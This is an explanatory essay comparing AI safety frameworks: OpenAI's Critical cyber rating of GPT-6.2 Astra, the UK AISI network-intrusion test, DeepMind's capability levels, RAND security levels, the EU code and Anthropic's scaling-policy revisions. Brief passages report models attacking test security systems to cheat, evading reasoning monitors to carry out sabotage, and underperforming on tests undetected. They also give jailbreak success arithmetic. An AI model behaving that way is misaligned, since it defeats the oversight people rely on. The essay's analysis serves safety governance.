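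By 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wanted developers to write a structured argument for safety before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups its safeguards under research, use by its own staff and release to the public. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

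OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework. It rated its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical at its launch in November, so the 2025 thresholds still seem to be in force, with newer rules for training and monitoring added. Those rules depend partly on what staff are doing with a model, as biosafety levels depend on the procedure. The August monitoring rules for training and testing with tools apply to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

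### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold by meeting either of two conditions.

OpenAI's main evidence concerned the condition about finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Astra built an attack on a hardened web browser that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user's account full control. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws.

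The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but one browser and one operating system are only two. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on all the evidence together, so the rating still involved judgement.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later produced evidence for the other condition, which concerns whole attacks from a general goal. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, both models broke in on every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

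| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI considers that these results support the Critical rating of both models. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Twelve successes also don't show that a model would always succeed, since one with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve attempts about 5% of the time. But the results would be hard to explain if the models couldn't attack well-protected networks by themselves.

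Critical is the top grade, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same rating even though the newer model did the job in about a third of the time. INES has the same limitation at its top level, 7.

### What the rating says about the released product

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, because AISI switched off their cyber safeguards for the tests. Testing without safeguards makes sense for a hazard rating. A household has to know how badly the drain cleaner burns to decide how strong a lock it needs, and a test with the cupboard locked would only show how good the lock is.

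OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after it announced the rating. People can now encounter the same model with quite different safeguards:

| Who uses Astra | Safeguards | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's testers | Cyber safeguards switched off | Critical |
| Defenders with special access, through a programme called Daybreak Blue | Looser, for advanced security work | Critical |
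| The general public | Full | Critical |

The rating is for the model itself, so it is the same in every row. It shows what an attacker could gain by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. How much help an attacker would get from the public version depends on the safeguards, so the rating doesn't show that.

OpenAI has published some evidence about those. In its tests of jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is:

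1 − 0.915^20 = about 83%

The attacker would reach the same odds against GPT-5.6 Sol in three or four attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI probably chose hard cases for its tests, so these numbers don't predict how often attacks succeed. They do show why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. It also uses programs that screen for misuse and sets Astra to refuse more requests from accounts that look risky.

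The rating also doesn't cover whether a model would attack something without being told to. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Both models can hack, but Astra seems less inclined to do so without permission.

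One of OpenAI's safeguards, monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, got weaker. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes there better than its predecessor did. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. It could also deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. This underperformance would matter more for a model rated below Critical, because it could make the rating too low.

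From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the hazard rose, refusals and behaviour improved, and monitoring became less reliable. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable for release, but the word "Critical" does not show whether that judgement was right.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. OpenAI kept doing smaller-scale training on Astra after 7 August, when it already suspected the model was Critical, and a strict reader might count this as a violation. OpenAI could reply that it only concluded the model was Critical on 1 September, and that by then it had set new requirements for security, monitoring and alignment. *Path to Astra* states that Critical safeguards must stop attackers from using the model for serious attacks and quickly catch the model if it acts without permission. Whether that counts as having "specified" a Critical standard depends on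 how much detail the word requires.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind first identifies critical capability levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. Because a CCL is defined without those safeguards, it is a hazard rating, and better safeguards can't lower it.

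DeepMind defines its levels separately for each domain, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, so its models have no overall level.

When a model reaches a CCL, DeepMind applies two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft, and deployment measures reduce misuse by people who have legitimate access. Before a public launch, DeepMind also reviews a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a CCL, as part of normal development.

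The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework introduced a new kind of level, "tracked capability levels", in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that mostly welcomes the update, the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have much the same weakness.

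### RAND's security levels

Version 3.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to state the security measures for each critical capability level (CCL). RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five of these security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a company's security should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
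| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 and a few days |
| SL2 | A professional hacker working alone | $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | A criminal gang, or an insider | Ten experts, $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | 100 experts, $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, $1 billion and several years |

The SL levels are protection levels, because they describe a company's security rather than the model. The steps between them are uneven, since the attacker's budget rises tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3.

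A biosafety level is a set of precautions, whereas a RAND level is defined by a result, as a safety integrity level is. RAND suggests measures for each level, but a company that took all of them and still lost its weights to a lone hacker would not have achieved SL2. A company can test its security by paying ten skilled hackers to attack it for a few months, but nobody will spend $1 billion on an attack to find out whether SL5 security works, so a claim to have reached SL5 would have to rest on argument. When RAND published the levels, it did not think SL5 was achievable yet.

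AI companies cite RAND's security levels as requirements. In the September 2025 version of its framework, DeepMind recommended security "generally aligned" with SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. DeepMind numbered all of these abilities "level 1", so the same capability number could correspond to three different security levels. Anthropic uses RAND's scale in the same way when it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry.

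These citations specify the security a model needs and don't show that any company has it. Readers can similarly mistake a required safety integrity level for an achieved one. Five levels may also be too few. The commentary on DeepMind's version 3.1 mentions a stricter "Security Level 2+", which, like New Zealand's Covid level 2.5, suggests that no existing level fit well.

### Europe lets developers write their own tiers

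The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter define their own "systemic risk tiers" instead of using a common scale. The tiers cover four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

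Developers must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may also include how it tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the scale always has room above the model, unlike OpenAI's scale for cyberattacks. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

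Developers then decide, with a safety margin, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they have to add safeguards or hold the model back. The code calls for a hazard rating and a separate decision about remaining risk, but each company can define "tier 2" differently. One might use it for models that help a novice make a known weapon, and another for models that help an expert make a new one.

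OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the EU code and a California law, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the newer definition includes a single incident that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be well above that threshold but far below the "hundreds of billions" in the Preparedness Framework.

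The table compares the frameworks. "Ability" means what a model can do without safeguards.

| Framework | What the number or grade is attached to | Do safeguards change it? | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023, score before safeguards | A model's ability | No | Tighter security at high or critical |
| OpenAI 2023, score after safeguards | The remaining risk | Yes | No release above medium, and no further development above high |
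| OpenAI since 2025, High and Critical | A model's ability in one category | No | Safeguards before release (in some categories) and security controls at High; safeguards during development too at Critical |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | A model's ability in one domain | No | Security measures, deployment measures and a safety case |
| RAND's security levels | The security around a model's weights | Yes, because the level measures them | Nothing by itself, but companies cite the levels as requirements |
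| EU code's risk tiers | Mainly a model's ability, as each developer defines it | Only if the developer's definition includes them | A decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

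## Should one number do both jobs? The arguments

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now all describe a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. This is some evidence against combined scales, but GovAI points out that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so the evidence is weaker than if the three had decided independently.

The argument for a combined scale is that people act on a simple signal, a rule fixed in advance holds up better under pressure at the moment of decision, and people can ignore a rating that doesn't require a response. If all three claims are true, it seems sensible to use one number for both the severity of the danger and the required response.

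### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of policies like Anthropic's, and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains the thinking. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

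In his main example, the ability is advising somebody on how to make and release a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines a college-educated person with no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The commitment applies if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that can't do this shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

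Karnofsky thinks such promises can appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous, because the safeguards are required only if the dangerous ability arrives. Someone who expects it next year expects to need the safeguards then, while someone who doubts it will ever arrive expects to do little more than run tests.

He also listed weaknesses. Voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing towards large profits, and tests will probably never rule out an ability completely. The approach also suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

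### Testing the premises

The best evidence that a simple signal gets people to act comes from Anthropic. The company wrote in 2026 that its policy "did incentivize" it to develop stronger safeguards, and gave its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons as the example. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Partners that offer the models on other platforms had to run the same classifiers. All these people had different managers and priorities, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic wouldn't have got as far without a public goal that everyone knew the company's leaders supported.

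The label "ASL-3" worked less well for security, where staff could start work without agreeing on what it required. Some believed the standard required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to model weights, while others believed it required much less. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met the less demanding interpretation without one of its main security projects, a limit on how fast data could leave its systems.

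Karnofsky worked on the policy himself, and nobody can compare Anthropic with a version of itself without levels. Some other companies have built similar classifiers without ASLs. The timing isn't evidence for a combined scale in particular. Anthropic was already hiring for ASL-3 while the label covered both models and safeguards, but it had separated the two by the time it applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. A simple signal also may not lead the public to act. In 2003, most Americans could name the current terrorism colour, but few had changed their routine.

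The argument for fixing a rule in advance is stronger. Once companies have seen a risk estimate, they have an incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that this is harder for a company that has already said how much risk it would accept.

How well such a rule works depends on the cost of being unprepared. Suppose certain safeguards cost $50 million to build in time, and there is a 30% chance that next year's model will need them. If the model needs them and they aren't ready, the company has to delay it, which costs $500 million. Being unprepared has an expected cost of $150 million (0.3 × 500), so building the safeguards now is cheaper. But if managers think there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the company would really accept the delay, the expected cost falls to $15 million and they may prefer to save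 the $50 million. And if nobody could build the safeguards in time at any price, the rule gives managers no reason to try and a reason to hope that the tests find nothing.

Anthropic's experience roughly fits this pattern. The company followed its rule for ASL-3 in 2025, although it had narrowed the security standard days earlier. For ASL-4, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves within about two years, except by pausing development or slowing it almost as much. He found that the urgency of the ASL-3 work had gone. In February 2026 Anthropic changed the rule.

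People may also change their minds about what is alarming. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as signs that an AI was deceiving people or pretending to share their goals. Models have since met or nearly met all of them, and development has continued. Nobody made those promises, and some of the change in attitude may come from better understanding rather than complacency. But the example is a good reason to write triggers down in advance.

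People can ignore a rating that doesn't require them to act. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company may produce a risk estimate and then carry on as planned, unless it has said beforehand which results would change its plans. But the response doesn't have to be part of the rating. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale, a separate trigger set off the international warning.

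Two of the premises therefore support a rule that ties a response to a danger, and such a rule works as well with separate numbers for the danger and the response as with one number for both. Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment has no numbered levels. Only the premise about simple signals supports using a single number, and most of the evidence for it comes from one company, which could give its own staff orders.

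### Five ways a combined scale can fail

People tend to apply a label for precautions to the hazard itself. Those who call Ebola a "BSL-4 virus" can forget to ask what the laboratory will do with it. The best reply is that specialists use the phrase as harmless shorthand, and that on a scale that rates both danger and precautions it would be correct. That is fair as long as everyone knows which kind of scale they are reading, but Axios mistook Anthropic's 2025 decision about safeguards for a rating of Claude Opus 4.

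Very different dangers can also get the same number. In 2023, ASL-3 covered both help with weapons and early signs that a model could copy itself. Filtering users' questions helps against weapon-making but does almost nothing to stop a model from copying itself. One defence of the single number is that any scale short enough to remember will group unlike things. Another is that different dangers often call for the same safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, as Karnofsky pointed out in 2024. Grouping does little harm where safeguards overlap, as they do a lot in microbiology, where a safety cabinet helps with many different microbes. Safeguards probably overlap less in AI.

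The definitions in a combined scale can become circular. If a level 4 model is one that needs level 4 safeguards, and level 4 safeguards are whatever a level 4 model needs, a company can choose easy safeguards and call them level 4, as Anthropic admitted it could have done. A combined scale can avoid this by defining the danger without mentioning safeguards, as Anthropic did for ASL-3 in 2023 by listing abilities. Separating the scales doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company that writes its own protection levels can make any of them easy. It probably helps more if outsiders define the levels, as RAND did for the security of model weights.

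Burdensome precautions tempt people to rate the danger low. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that models lacked the abilities that would have required a pause or slowdown, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Anthropic had already given danger and safeguards separate scales, so the pressure came from the rule that linked them. Any rule with burdensome consequences will have this effect, and Koessler and colleagues expect it from limits on risk too. They suggest bringing in outside assessors, or having different assessors estimate different steps on the way to an attack, so that no one person can produce the answer the company wants.

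A company can also reduce the pressure by making the consequences milder. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, which no longer required a pause under the rewritten policy. That fits Karnofsky's prediction that it would be easier to be honest once less depended on the answer. But this is only one case, and a company selling shares has other reasons not to mislead people.

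Finally, people may take meeting a level as proof that the work is safe. In Bishop's example, developers followed the methods for safety integrity level 1 and still seemed to miss its target failure rate by a wide margin. A standard people can meet is better than a perfect assessment they never finish, but somebody still has to check how much risk remains.

### Campos: a level doesn't say how much risk is acceptable

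About five weeks after Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, criticised such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). In risk management, an organisation normally begins by deciding how much harm it will accept, and with what probability. It then lists everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and adds safeguards until the remaining risk is within its limits. Campos thought that scaling policies went straight to abilities and safeguards without setting any limits.

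Anthropic had called it "unlikely", for example, that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own outside the company. Campos objected that it makes a huge difference whether this means 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. METR had suggested a trigger for models that could make most people with a life sciences degree as good at developing biological weapons as specialists are. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could manage it, which nobody can answer without setting an acceptable level of risk. He objected to the safeguards for the same reason. ASL-3 security left a significant chance that Russia or China would steal a model, and he asked what would follow from that.

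Campos also informally polled some forecasters and AI safety researchers around him on the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Their answers were several times higher than 1%, and as high as 5%. Humanity has survived the eighteen months since Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, but this is weak evidence against the estimates, because even at 5% a year the chance of surviving that long is about 93%.

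Campos's sharpest criticism was of what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company carry on despite the danger if it believes that less careful competitors would otherwise take the lead. He argued that every company thinks it is one of the good ones. The first version of Anthropic's policy limited the clause to an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened it, and the third made the company's future safeguards depend largely on competitors.

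Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*, replied that he agreed they were insufficient. He thought the question was whether adopting them would make better regulation easier later, and he expected governments to have many more chances to act. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger wrote that the case for the policies had always depended on their becoming regulation, and that this was now extremely unlikely. Laws in California, New York and the European Union do require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Karnofsky doesn't think any regulation has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

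Anthropic has since answered part of the criticism. Campos wanted each policy to identify measures sufficient to manage the risks, and the 2026 rewrite includes such recommendations for the whole industry. The new Risk Reports also assess the remaining risk, but only in words, so his question about what "unlikely" means still applies.

### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues agree with Campos that companies should decide how much risk is acceptable, but they doubt that anybody can measure the risks of AI well enough to rely on such a limit directly. They suggest that a company first set a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. The company would use this to help set its capability thresholds, and then base its everyday decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

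Suppose a company decides that a new model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It expects a million users and guesses that 1 in 100,000 of them would attempt such an attack in any year, which makes 10 attempts. If the model has no safeguards and raises each attacker's chance of success by 1 in 500, it adds:

10 × 1/500 = 0.02, or about a 1 in 50 chance per year

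That is 200 times the limit, so the safeguards have to stop 99.5% of the attempts. The company can also work backwards to find how capable a model can be before it needs safeguards. With 10 attempts a year, the model reaches the limit when it raises each attacker's chance of success by 1 in 100,000.

No trial with volunteers could detect such a small change. The result also depends heavily on the guesses. If the model raised each attacker's chance by 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 500, the safeguards would have to stop 99.95% of attempts. The limit is also a political choice, and this one is lenient. Under one British limit for transporting dangerous substances, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable, and a 1 in a million chance is acceptable. With a limit of 1 in a million, the safeguards in the example would have to stop 99.995% of attempts.

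For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Calculating the risk is still useful because it shows which guesses the result depends on. It also lets a company compare cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so it doesn't spend heavily on the smaller danger.

They preferred capability thresholds for everyday decisions because they thought companies could assess abilities with much less uncertainty than risks. Anthropic's long "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons makes that advantage look smaller.

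### Does dropping the numbers leave a company less bound?

The 2026 rewrite raised the opposite worry, that a company may prepare less without numbered requirements. GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the change, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and GovAI doubted that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would do the same while the company carried on.

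GovAI also noted that Anthropic previously planned strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors had none, but under the new policy it plans more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Some critics felt misled. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, said he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Another complaint was that people were ignoring how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain when it sold shares.

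Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of responsible scaling policies. METR's first post about them had already suggested escape clauses. Some supporters did expect more, and *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence, listed a higher probability of a pause among the ways Anthropic's policy reduced risk.

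Karnofsky had also argued for revision before he joined the company. His *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024) recommended releasing risk policies early and then improving them, as AI companies do with their products. But people rely on a promise in a way that they don't rely on an early version of a product.

He believes the old policy got most of its force from the embarrassment of missing a public goal. He argues that an ambitious but achievable goal works better than one nobody can reach. The example with the $50 million safeguards supports him on unreachable goals, but less so on reachable ones, where a credible threat of delay makes preparation more worthwhile.

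There is a little evidence so far that a company will do safety work that no numbered level requires. Anthropic finished its automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early, although in February it had only "moderate confidence" that it could do it at all. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and GovAI had warned that the company would be grading itself.

The announcement in November 2026 that Anthropic had met its automated research threshold was a mild test of GovAI's prediction about public reactions. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the *Financial Times* covered the announcement, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

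GovAI became more positive on reflection. It had never thought a pause likely, and it saw only three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk. GovAI preferred the third, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more information. It also suggested commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain ability.

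Anthropic's rewritten policy dropped both the promise to pause and the numbered levels for future models. The critics' objections are mostly about the promise. Anthropic could have promised to pause until it had a strong argument for safety without using levels, and the old levels didn't prevent it from changing the policy. Numbered levels do help outsiders see when a company has broken a promise, because "ASL-4 security isn't in place" is easier to establish than "the argument isn't strong enough". But that works only if somebody has defined the level, and Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4.

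### Three remedies and one model

At least three methods keep the link between danger and response without using one number for both. To compare them, suppose the company in the earlier calculation has finished its model. The model can meaningfully help people with basic training make a known biological weapon. It also writes code well, though it couldn't replace the company's researchers. The company wants to offer it to a million people as a chatbot, to 400 scientists at vetted vaccine laboratories, and to its own engineers as an agent that edits the company's code.

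One remedy is to publish two ratings and a rule that links them. The company could grade dangers from A to D and protection from 1 to 4, using letters for one scale so that readers don't assume the grades must match. Its public rule might require protection level 3 for grade C in biology. A model's entry would then read "biology C, protection required 3, protection in place 3".

This takes little work, and outsiders can see at once whether the company says it has followed its rule. But it matches safeguards to risks poorly. Level 3 filters would block many questions that vaccine scientists need to ask, and the biology grade is no help with an agent that might damage the company's code. The company would probably invent a "level 2.5", and it would still be tempted to give the model a B.

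The company could instead use a grid of dangers and activities. This is closer to how laboratories choose a biosafety level.

| Danger | Public chatbot | Vaccine laboratories | Agent in the company's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known weapons: high | Filters on all questions and answers | Identity checks and lighter filters | Access for named engineers only |
| Sabotage by the model: moderate | No extra measures | No extra measures | A person reviews every change |

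The grid fits the model much better, but it is more work. With four dangers, three grades for each and four activities, the company would have 48 cells to fill in and defend, and each new activity would add 12 more. Instead of understating a model's danger, a company might be tempted to count a barely vetted customer as a "laboratory". Few members of the public would read a table with 48 cells.

The third remedy is a written safety argument, which would set out the calculation and the evidence for each figure. For the chatbot, the company would have to show that its filters stop 99.5% of attempts. The laboratories have only 400 users, so at the same rate of attempts per user the company would expect 0.004 attempts a year there. Even without filters, the laboratories would add a risk of about 1 in 125,000 a year, which supports the case for lighter filters there. Because both uses share the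 limit of 1 in 10,000, the chatbot's filters would have to stop slightly more than 99.5% of attempts.

A critic could identify which step of this argument to challenge. For example, vaccine scientists already have laboratory skills, so the model might help a malicious scientist much more than an ordinary user. But the argument would take months to write, and only specialists could judge it. Few organisations could review such an argument as METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report. Companies may also redact the most useful evidence, and outsiders would struggle to compare two companies' arguments.

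Suppose that a fault then switches off the chatbot's filters for a tenth of conversations, and nobody notices for months. Anthropic had an eleven-month gap in its own classifiers, so this isn't far-fetched. The filters now miss all the attempts in that tenth and 0.5% of the rest:

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.005) = about 10.5% of attempts get through

The chatbot's risk rises to about 1 in 480 a year, roughly 21 times the limit. What the public learns when the company reports the fault depends on the remedy:

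| Remedy | What the public would learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers and a rule | Protection was below the required level 3 | Treats very different uses alike |
| Grid of dangers and activities | The chatbot failed its requirement, but the laboratories and the agent met theirs | Many cells to write, defend and keep up to date |
| Written safety argument | The risk was about 21 times the company's limit, if its guesses were right | Slow to write, and only specialists can check it |

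The company could combine these, for instance by printing the two numbers on the first page of the written argument. This would add almost nothing to the cost, and people who never read the argument could still see whether the company had met its own requirement. None of the three would have revealed the fault sooner, because the company could have found it only by testing the filters while people were using them.
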